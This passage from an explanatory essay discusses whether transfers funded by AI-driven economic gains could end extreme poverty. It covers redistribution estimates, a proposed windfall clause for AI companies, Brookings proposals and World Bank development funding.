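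Transfers also can't do much about poverty at a higher line. When Roser made his estimate, sharing the world's income equally would have given everyone about $16 a day, more than eight times the extreme poverty line of the time ($1.90) but only about half his poverty line for rich countries. On these figures, redistributing existing output could nearly end extreme poverty but couldn't bring everyone up to the higher line. The Center for Global Development's *Economic Growth is Necessary to Reduce Global Poverty* replies to Olivier De Schutter, a UN expert on poverty who wants governments to focus on inequality rather than growth. It agrees that lower inequality matters, but argues that a decent standard of living for everyone will also require growth.

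### Sharing the gains from AI across borders

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI adds about $11 trillion to US output in 2030, and the $510 billion cost of the transfers would be less than 5% of that gain. It would be about 18% of the gain in the substantial scenario and nearly all of it in the modest one. Paying to end extreme poverty from AI's gains alone therefore depends on AI having a very large effect.

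Collecting the money is harder because, as Korinek and Stiglitz point out, no institution can tax the winners in one country to compensate the losers in another. Sharing across borders would have to rely on aid budgets, treaties or promises by companies and their owners.

In 2020, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause for AI companies. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. It would give up little by promising early, when nobody knows which company will succeed, but the clause would raise nothing until profits reached that size. A company with profits equal to 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year, would have to give up nearly half of them to cover the $510 billion on its own.

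Other proposals don't depend on money from AI. Brookings describes a plan to reduce poverty through cash transfers to poor households. In a 2023 Brookings paper, Homi Kharas and John McArthur proposed a fund to end extreme poverty that would give poor households wealth instead of a yearly income. This could cost less in the long run if families invested the money at a good return. Sahoo and colleagues note that some poor households have far better investment opportunities than the managers of an endowment.

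Existing commitments are much smaller than these plans would need. In December 2024, governments agreed a record $100 billion package for the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for 78 low-income countries, according to the World Bank (2024). Such packages normally last three years, so this is about $33 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the $318 billion. It also has to pay for much more than cash transfers. The World Bank (2026) reports that donors have cut other aid sharply since 2024, which has left African governments with less money to protect people during economic shocks.
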